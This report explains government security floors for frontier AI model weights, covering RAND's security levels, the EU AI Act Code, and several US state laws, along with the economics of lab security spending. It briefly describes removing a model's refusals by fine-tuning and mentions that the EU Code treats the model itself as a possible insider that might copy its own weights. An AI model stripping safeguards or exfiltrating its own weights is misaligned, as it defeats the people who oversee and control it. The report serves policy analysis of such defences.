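# Government security standards for frontier model weights and labs' own security spending

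## Model weights, the threat of theft, and what a security floor is

An AI model's weights are the numbers its developer sets by training it, and anyone who copies them can run the model without training it. Frontier models are those about as capable as the most advanced ones available at the time. The companies that develop them, called labs, already pay to protect their weights because a theft would give their product to a rival. Governments have begun to require such protection too, because a stolen model could also harm people who have no stake in the company.

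A legal minimum for security does not necessarily increase a lab's total security spending. The lab may spend more, pay for the required measures out of the rest of its security budget, or already meet the requirement. Which of these happens depends partly on what thieves want to steal and what it takes to stop them.

### What a thief gets

A language model converts text into numbers, then repeatedly multiplies and adds to produce a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the multipliers and offsets in these calculations, and a model has billions of them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, which is expensive. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's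 GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites development costs of hundreds of millions of dollars for a closed model, meaning one whose weights the lab keeps to itself.

Running a finished model costs far less than training it. RAND estimated the cost for GPT-4's generation at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. Besides the weights and computers, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. The architecture is a small amount of information that many employees know, and RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

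A thief who takes only the weights does not get the lab's methods for building its next model, which are in source code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats these methods as a separate asset, with 44 routes of attack and five security levels of its own. Without them, the thief has a copy of today's model but may fall behind when the lab trains a better one. Even so, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that a theft could erase years of technological advantage, because the thief bypasses the research that produced the model.

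The thief also escapes the lab's safeguards. A lab that serves its model over the internet can filter and monitor its use and close the accounts of people who abuse it, as Anthropic says it did with accounts that misused Claude. A thief who runs the stolen weights elsewhere faces none of these controls. The lab has also trained the model to refuse certain requests, and this training is stored in the weights, so the stolen copy still refuses. But the thief can remove the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers did this cheaply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. It also notes that researchers removed such protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. Removing them therefore doesn't strictly require having the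 weights, but having them makes it far cheaper and leaves the developer no way to undo it.

These experiments concern published models, but someone with a stolen copy is in the same technical position, and perhaps a better one. A developer that plans to publish its model can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities for open-weight models. A lab that plans to keep its model closed has less reason to filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore warns that stolen closed weights might lack all the mitigations found in open ones and be held by people unrestrained by reputation, law or customers.

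A theft harms the lab, which loses its lead and revenue and so has a commercial reason to buy protection. It also harms people outside the lab, and RAND treated the public interest in preventing this external harm as an additional motive for security.

### Who might steal weights, and what would stop them

Later standards build on the scale in RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government information-security specialists, and listed ways an attacker could reach the weights. They included a route if they found a real-world example, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public. The list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and guessed passwords to bribery, tampering by suppliers and armed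 break-in. A few are specific to AI, such as distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers without accessing the weights.

The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind their operations, from amateurs to the most capable states running top-priority operations. With the experts' help, they scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each class against an average technology company with ordinary commercial defences. By these scores, eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a lab that thinks only about criminals could overlook all eight.

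The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes of attacker. RAND placed each measure at the level of the weakest attacker who could plausibly use the route that the measure blocks, then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication, best-effort encryption of the weights |
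| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, encryption keys in a managed system, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, the lab's own insiders | Access only through interfaces that hinder copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on output built into hardware, protection of the weights while the model runs, four layers |
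| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach for the time being. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a number in the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Specialists therefore broadly endorse the measures a government would require at SL2,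 but a government that requires SL4 has to take a side in a dispute they have not settled.

### From a scale to a list of controls

RAND presented its 2024 benchmarks as information for security teams and said explicitly that they were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Two documents from 2026 come closer to something a regulator could adopt.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, lists 262 controls for the middle level of the scale. RAND adapted them from Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, to counter 31 attack vectors that it rates as highly feasible. It designed the controls to be introduced in stages within six to twelve months, though the actual time may differ. It is also uncertain how far labs are from SL3. Two unnamed sources placed OpenAI and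 Anthropic at or just below that level in a Financial Times report, which Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed in December 2026. Reuters could not verify the report.

SL5, the top of the scale, now has a draft standard too. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical work involves security engineers from the labs. The standard also builds on the NIST catalogue, listing only what SL5 requires beyond existing baselines. It is meant to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with state infrastructure and a budget of up to $1 billion. It is written mainly for a lab close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for speeding up its own research than for serving customers.

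The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", each confined to one building, where only approved and signed code may run. Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, so the weights cannot leave quickly even if every other defence fails. The limit works because a frontier model's weights are so large, on the order of terabytes. To take invented but plausible figures, two terabytes would take about 185 days to pass through a link capped at one megabit per second.

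That protection constrains research. Any larger transfer between enclaves must be made on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this rule may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. Current AI chips also don't meet the group's requirements, and the group leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Because buildings and chips take years to plan, this first version concentrates on preparations with long lead times. The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. A floor at SL5 would need much more lead time than one at SL3, which RAND estimates could in principle take effect within a year of its adoption.

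### What is known of actual thefts

Few leaks of frontier model weights are publicly known. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it did record other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

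A closer case is that of Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Hackers broke into its systems twice in October 2026, and it notified customers of the second break-in on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Investigators attributed the first to a well-known criminal group that was after money, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). In the second, the intruders got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines, and they reached datasets and "other AI-related data".

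The evidence on whether that included weights is secondhand. The Russian business outlet Инк, summarising the company's statement, lists model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, mentions partially created models in connection with the first breach. Neither account indicates that anyone obtained the closed weights of a frontier model, and Fireworks is a hosting company that gives developers access to open models. If the accounts are right, though, ordinary intruders have reached the weights of at least some AI models, and the second time they got in through a supplier, which is one of RAND's nine categories of attack.

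Such a short record is weak evidence of safety. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. RAND observed that most intrusions by the most skilled groups last for years before being discovered, and many of its national-security interviewees said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record would look much the same whether states had secretly stolen weights or had never tried.

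### What a security floor is

A security floor is the minimum protection that a government requires for model weights. Other sectors already have similar requirements, and a RAND study of how to strengthen security at AI developers drew on compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors. A prescriptive standard lists the measures a lab must take, such as keeping the weights only on servers. Under an outcome-based standard, the lab chooses its own measures but must achieve a specified result, such as keeping out a cybercrime syndicate.

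Suppose a lab spends 100 units a year on security, 50 of them on controls that a new floor covers. The law will specify controls or results rather than a sum, but suppose compliance costs this lab 80. The floor therefore raises spending on the covered controls by 30, which is the mandated increase. The floor's effect on the lab's whole security effort also depends on the other 50, which the lab remains free to change.

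If total spending rises only from 100 to 110, the lab has paid for 20 of the mandated 30 by cutting other security work. This report calls that displacement; economists would call it crowding out. The displaced share is one minus the ratio of the rise in total spending to the mandated increase, which here is 1 − 10/30, or two-thirds. A negative share means that the lab has added more than the law required, so the floor complements private spending. If the lab already spends more on the covered controls than compliance would cost, the mandated increase is zero and the floor overlaps with existing practice.

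| Cost of meeting the floor | Mandated increase | Total spending afterwards | Spending outside the floor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 100 | 20 | Full displacement |
| 80 | 30 | 110 | 30 | Two-thirds displaced |
| 80 | 30 | 130 | 50 | Purely additive |
| 80 | 30 | 145 | 65 | Complement |
| 40 | 0 | 100 | 50 | Overlap |

These definitions don't show which row describes a real lab. They also rely on the assumption that the lab would have kept spending 100 without the floor, which is risky in an industry whose budgets grow quickly. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish a lab that would have reached 130 anyway from one that reached it because of the floor. The right comparison is with what the lab would have spent in the same year without the rule, which nobody can observe directly.

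### Why spending is not protection

Even a complete account of spending would not show whether the weights are secure, because an attacker needs only one way in. RAND stressed that different kinds of attack are often independent paths to the weights, so extra investment against malicious code does not make up for a gap in physical security or staff vetting. A single forgotten copy can defeat expensive protections elsewhere. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

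A lab can spend more on security and still make its weights easier to steal. Suppose a determined attacker tries three independent routes, through software, staff and buildings, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A floor then obliges the lab to harden its software, which halves the risk on that route to 5 per cent. The lab pays for part of the work by vetting its staff less carefully, which doubles the risk on that route to 20 per cent. The chance of theft rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90), or about 32 per cent, even though total spending may well have gone up, as in the row where it reaches 110. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If the displaced spending had been useless, for example, the chance of theft would have fallen.

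A lab can make its weights safer without increasing its security budget, for example by reducing the number of people who can access them. This costs little money but slows research, and RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like this, which affect productivity and how people work together. Heavy spending also does not guarantee security. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested a great deal in security and still suffered severe breaches.

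## What governments require of labs today

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws that specifically address the security of frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires an adequate level of protection, and a code of practice describes what that could involve. The three states instead require each large lab to publish and follow its own security plan. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require these labs to hire an outside auditor every year.

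| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom its duties on weights cover | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, by presumption those above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| What it demands for weights | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure; the Code lists measures | A published plan that covers the security of unreleased weights, and compliance with it | As in California | As in California |
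| Who sets the level | The law, in general terms; labs that sign the Code name the attackers they will stop | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| How a lab shows compliance | Reports to the EU's AI Office | Published plan and reports | Published plan and reports | Published plan and reports, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
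| Date of effect | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plan and audit from January 2028 |

Training operations are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. Legislators use the number of operations as a rough guide to how capable the model will be. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one and applies regardless of the company's revenue, so it covers more models.

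### The EU's duty and the Code that explains it

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter assumed these duties would fall on only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold for systemic risk could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the European Commission to update it.

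Article 55 doesn't specify whether a lab has to keep out a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, partly clarifies this. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a lab that doesn't sign still has the duty under Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that labs might sign because regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way.

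A signatory first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, the lab's own insiders, and any other attackers the lab expects, given how capable its models are and will become. The Code does not list states, so a lab must plan for a state attack only if it expects one. A lab that has warned publicly about foreign espionage would find it awkward to claim that it expects no such attack.

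The Code's appendix sets 25 objectives and pairs each with at least one measure. Many of the measures protect the weights in storage, in transit and in use. Under these measures, the lab keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, so that none is forgotten. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and keeps the encryption keys on a dedicated security chip. It decrypts the weights only for legitimate use, into memory that does not retain them afterwards. While the model is running, the lab uses confidential computing, in which the hardware shields the weights from other software on the machine.

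Other measures concern the people and programs that can reach the weights. The lab gives access only to those that need it and reviews that access at least every six months. It limits how fast data can leave through any interface to the weights. It runs background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter them, and periodically tests staff integrity. The Code also treats the model as a possible insider, so the lab must isolate it in case it tries to copy its own weights elsewhere.

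The Code's security standard is partly prescriptive and partly outcome-based. A lab may replace a listed measure with another if it explains to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, how the substitute achieves the same objective. The Code calls for several measures only "as appropriate", including confidential computing, attacks staged by the lab's own testers, and reviews by outside security experts. It calls for the outside reviews only if the lab's internal expertise is inadequate, and the lab is the first to judge whether it is.

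Most of the list corresponds approximately to SL3 on RAND's scale. Every signatory must name non-state outsiders and insiders as attackers, and these are roughly the groups that SL3 should stop. RAND's additions at that level include hardened interfaces and insider-threat measures. Confidential computing belongs to SL4, but the Code does not strictly require it. The appendix has no equivalent of SL4's hardware limits on output or its four layers of security. The match with SL3 is only approximate because many of the Code's objectives are broad, while RAND's catalogue for that level is far more detailed. The Code mentions RAND's 2024 report as guidance that labs can compare their measures against, but it does not adopt any of RAND's levels.

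A signatory shows compliance mainly by reporting on itself. By the time it puts a model on the market, it gives the AI Office a report that states the Security Goal, describes the measures and explains how they meet the goal. If the AI Office considers the lab to be acting in good faith, the lab may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the lab updates the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a stronger one is about to replace it. The lab sends the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. It also attaches reports from outside security reviews, if it has any and confidentiality allows. If its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the theft of weights, the lab must send a first report within five days of learning of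 the involvement.

The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent external harm, since a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. As a result, a model covered this year may be exempt next year if someone releases the weights of a more capable one.

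The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### One template in three American states

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws, and the law firm DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing a core template.

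Under that template, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of the listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A framework under California's law must cover ten subjects, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The seventh is how the lab secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

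The three laws require no more than that to protect weights. They don't specify which attackers labs must defend against or which measures they must take, and they set no minimum level of security. In a press release, the California State Senate described SB 53 as codifying safety and security commitments that labs had already made voluntarily.

The plan still has legal force, because a lab can be fined for not following its own framework. Suppose one lab promises background checks for everyone who can reach its weights, while another promises only passwords and a second login step. The first lab breaks the law if it forgets to vet ten contractors, but the second can skip background checks entirely without breaking the law, although its weights may be much easier to steal.

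A lab can also change the promises in its framework. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statutes in New York and Illinois do not forbid changes that weaken security.

A stricter standard could enter these plans through the requirement that the framework describe how the lab incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If RAND's SL3 controls became such a standard, a covered lab would have to describe how it dealt with them, though it would not necessarily have to adopt them.

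The phrase "unreleased model weights" could mean the weights of models that the lab has not yet launched, or any weights that it has not published, including those of closed models already in use. New York and Illinois define "model weight" but not "unreleased". The broader reading fits the purpose better, since a closed model is still worth stealing after its launch. It also matches the EU Code, which requires protection until the lab publishes or deletes the weights.

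Developers below the revenue threshold do not have to write a framework, so a young lab with a very capable model and $100 million in revenue has no duty to publish a security plan. New York and Illinois still require such developers, if they train a frontier model, to publish a short report on each new model and to report critical safety incidents, but neither duty requires them to protect the weights. California's legislators acknowledged in their bill's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

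### When a lab must report a theft

In New York and Illinois, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its frontier model's weights would not have to report the theft under this rule if nobody had been hurt and the theft did not meet another part of the definition.

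The New York State Senate's original bill treated the theft, inadvertent release or escape of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act instead requires actual injury. Much of the harm from a theft may come long after the theft, when the lab can do least about it, so the narrower definition removes the warning when it would be most useful. The EU Code's five-day deadline applies whether or not anyone has been injured.

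Both states also exclude lost equity value from property damage. If a theft cut a lab's market value by $50 billion, that loss would not count toward the $1 billion threshold. The exclusion fits laws concerned with external harm, and shareholders already have a reason to press for security that protects their investment.

### New York and Illinois go further in different ways

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state but exempts universities engaged in academic research. Labs must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework; the Illinois act does not include the words "in detail".

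New York also has a new office within its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, that receives incident reports, publishes a list of covered developers and charges them for its running costs. The office may adopt rules to implement the act. The examples in the statute concern reporting and publication, such as requiring labs to send in their frameworks. The office could probably use this power to find out more about how labs protect their weights, but it is doubtful that it could set a minimum level of protection, because the act contains none to implement.

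Illinois requires labs to undergo an audit, which California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement is in the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026.

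The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, when labs must start filing disclosure statements about their ownership and contacts. Under section 10, the duty to write and follow a framework, which includes the weight-security item, begins on 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* instead gives 1 January 2027 as the start of the duty to safeguard weights.

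The lab chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in "the safety of frontier models". The act does not require experience in information security, although someone skilled at testing whether a model gives dangerous answers may know little about protecting a data centre.

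The auditor mainly determines whether the lab has substantially complied with section 10. For weights, that means checking whether the lab has a plan and follows it. The auditor also assesses the lab's internal controls in detail, explains any material deviations and may recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the planned protection would stop a particular attacker, so an audit can find that a lab has followed its plan even if the plan is weak.

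The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. This access creates a small security risk, which the act lets the lab limit by requiring the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies or notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the lab may redact what they see on the same grounds. Details of how a lab protects its weights are the most likely to be redacted, so Illinois officials may know less about those protections than the EU's AI Office knows about a signatory's.

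### Penalties and the threat from Washington

In all three states only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, and private citizens cannot sue under the New York and Illinois acts. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that can incur it and 0.01 per cent for a company with revenue of $10 billion. How much this matters depends on how likely a regulator is to find a violation and on what else the lab would lose, such as its reputation or a government contract.

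The state laws may not last in their present form. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an order by President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The article names the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. The president's later policy framework also calls for federal law to override state rules, including those on AI development.

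If a federal law requires incident reporting and independent audits equivalent to those in the Illinois act, Illinois can designate that law. A lab that follows the federal rules then complies with the Illinois act to that extent. New York allows the same, but only for incident reports. Labs would avoid doing the same work twice, and the states would keep some power to act if a lab broke the federal rule.

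### Federal measures on AI

The best-known federal measure of 2026 is Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which President Trump issued in June and which concerns what a model can do. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and an executive order cannot create new duties for companies unless Congress has already granted the power.

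The White House has decided to keep the framework secret. Semafor, a news site, reported that it serves to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of frontier models and that officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab could pass a review of whether its model can find weaknesses in other people's software even if the model's weights were badly protected. A stolen model is more dangerous if it is good at breaking into computers. The framework may contain terms on how labs and reviewers must guard a model during the 30 days, but outsiders can't check.

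The review reportedly excludes American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). That exclusion would make sense in a rule against theft, since nobody needs to steal published weights. It is harder to explain in a review of dangerous capabilities, because publishing the weights makes those capabilities available to everyone.

A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would create binding duties. De Mooy describes transparency mandates, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The state laws cover similar subjects. Security testing can mean testing what a model could do to others or testing the defences around it, and only the second would bear directly on theft. A separate proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce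 Department to notify congressional leaders after it received a report of a serious incident, but would not require labs to prevent incidents.

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires and to add them to its procurement rules. A lab could avoid these standards by not selling to the department.

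In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The department still has export powers over AI, and it used them against Anthropic in June 2026, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts. An export licence governs where a company may lawfully send its model, so it protects weights from theft only if the government attaches security conditions to it.

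### Which of these is a floor

Of the four laws in the table, only the EU's AI Act sets a minimum level of security. The Act's wording is too vague to match any level on RAND's scale, but for labs that sign the Code, the minimum is roughly SL3. A lab that does not sign must persuade the Commission that its alternative measures are adequate, and the Code is the obvious benchmark for officials to use. Even for signatories the minimum is not strict, because they may substitute other measures and initially decide for themselves what is appropriate.

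The laws of California, New York and Illinois require a large lab to have a plan for protecting its weights and to follow it. A lab whose plan reaches only SL1 may comply in full. If a lab writes down what it already does, the laws don't require it to spend more on security, though it must pay for the paperwork and, in Illinois, an auditor.

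## The case that a floor adds to what labs spend

California, New York and Illinois let each lab decide how well to protect its weights, so a lab there will choose the level that suits it. Supporters of a floor think this level is too low for everyone else, and that a lab required to exceed it will spend more on security overall. They argue that outsiders bear much of the harm from a theft, that a careful lab falls behind careless rivals, and that a government can provide help that labs can't buy. The reasoning is mostly economic theory. Data on labs' security budgets are scarce, so the evidence comes from interviews, surveys of other companies and labs' public commitments.

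### Harm that the lab does not pay for

Economists often start from a model that Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002. In the model, a company will suffer a loss if attackers break in, and it can make a break-in less likely by spending on security. The first measures help a great deal and later ones help less. The company should keep spending until another dollar of security reduces its expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) by only one dollar. For the formulas Gordon and Loeb used to relate spending to the probability of a breach, the company should never spend more than about 37 per cent of the loss it would expect if it spent nothing.

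Take an invented lab and count in millions of dollars. If the lab spends z, the probability of a theft is 0.4/(1 + 0.01z). Spending nothing leaves a 40 per cent risk, spending 100 halves it, and halving it again takes another 200. If a theft would cost the lab 1,000, its total expected cost is

z + 1,000 × 0.4/(1 + 0.01z).

When a lab has spent z million, spending another million lowers the expected loss by 4/(1 + 0.01z)² million. This reduction equals one million when z is 100, so the lab spends 100 million and still faces a 20 per cent risk.

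*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) extends the model to external harm by adding other people's losses to the same calculation. If those losses would be 8,000 million, the total harm is 9,000 million. One more million of spending then saves 36/(1 + 0.01z)² million, so society benefits from further spending until z reaches 500 and the risk is 6.7 per cent. The lab still stops at 100, where a further million would save it about one million and save everyone else about eight million.

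A floor of 300 closes half of the gap in spending and most of the gap in cost:

| | Spending | Risk of theft | Expected cost to the lab | Expected cost to society, including the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 100 | 20% | 300 | 1,900 |
| Floor of 300 | 300 | 10% | 400 | 1,200 |
| Best for society | 500 | 6.7% | 567 | 1,100 |

The lab pays 200 more for security and its expected loss falls by 100, so the floor costs it a net 100. Outsiders gain 800, so society as a whole gains 700. Total security spending has to rise by the full mandated 200 because the model includes only one kind of security spending, so the lab has nothing else to cut.

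A regulator would not need to know these figures precisely. With total harm at 9,000, any floor between 100 and 1,700 leaves society better off than no floor. A floor of 300 is worth its cost once the external harm exceeds 1,000, which is no more than the lab's own loss. But the size of the external harm is a matter of judgement. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that frontier AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, offers little precedent for a private company's security lapse doing serious harm to society.

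Opponents can reply that a lab already bears some of this harm. Courts may make it pay damages, customers may leave, and the people who run it may care about the public. A lab that expected to bear 3,000 of the 8,000 would spend 300 without being told to, and the floor would merely overlap with what it already does. The argument for a floor therefore depends on how much of the harm the lab does not bear. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used court cases to gauge how large the external effects of breaches are and how far the law makes companies bear them.

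Courts would find it hard to hold a lab liable for harm done with stolen weights. Even for ordinary breaches, Naghizadeh and Liu consider liability costly because it is difficult to establish what caused the damage (*Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, 2013). Someone harmed by an attack planned with a stolen model would have to show which model the attackers used, which lab it came from and what that lab did wrong, possibly years after the theft. A lab also cannot pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to consider harm beyond that sum.

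The senior executives whom Gordon and his co-authors interviewed gave little, if any, weight to external harm when they decided what to spend. Their case studies of Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase suggest that reputation puts only weak pressure on companies. A major breach often hurt that year's earnings but usually had no significant long-term effect on measures such as the share price. According to the US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), private companies in general may rationally spend less than society would want because of external costs.

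None of these companies was a frontier lab. Lab executives talk about public danger far more than retailers do, and several labs have published commitments to tighten security as their models improve. But attitudes differ between labs. Mitch and colleagues cite Meta's then chief AI scientist, who called fears of a threat to society "preposterously ridiculous". A lab that shares his view will count almost none of the 8,000.

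Some attacks would hardly hurt the lab. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay by Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's 2024 scale, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime. The lab's profits would not suffer in peacetime. The lab might likewise lose few customers if a state copied the weights and used them quietly, so it would have the least incentive to guard against the thieves who most threaten the public.

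### Rivals that do not wait

Security slows research when staff have to wait for permission to use the weights or cannot copy them where they want to work. A lab that accepts these delays risks falling behind one that doesn't. Mitch and colleagues argue that labs may therefore be discouraged from investing in security if they believe their peers are not doing so, and they cite former employees who said frontier labs were lax about security for fear of slowing progress. Nevo calls the result a race to the bottom.

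The table illustrates the argument with invented payoffs for two labs that each choose to be fast or secure. Lab A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Lab B is fast | Lab B is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is fast | 5, 5 | 8, 3 |
| Lab A is secure | 3, 8 | 6, 6 |

If B is secure, A gets 8 by being fast and 6 by being secure. If B is fast, A gets 5 by being fast and 3 by being secure. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both labs choose to be fast and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by being secure. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be secure doesn't solve it, because each lab gains 2 by breaking the promise. A floor solves it if a lab that cheats expects to lose more than 2 in penalties. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 4.

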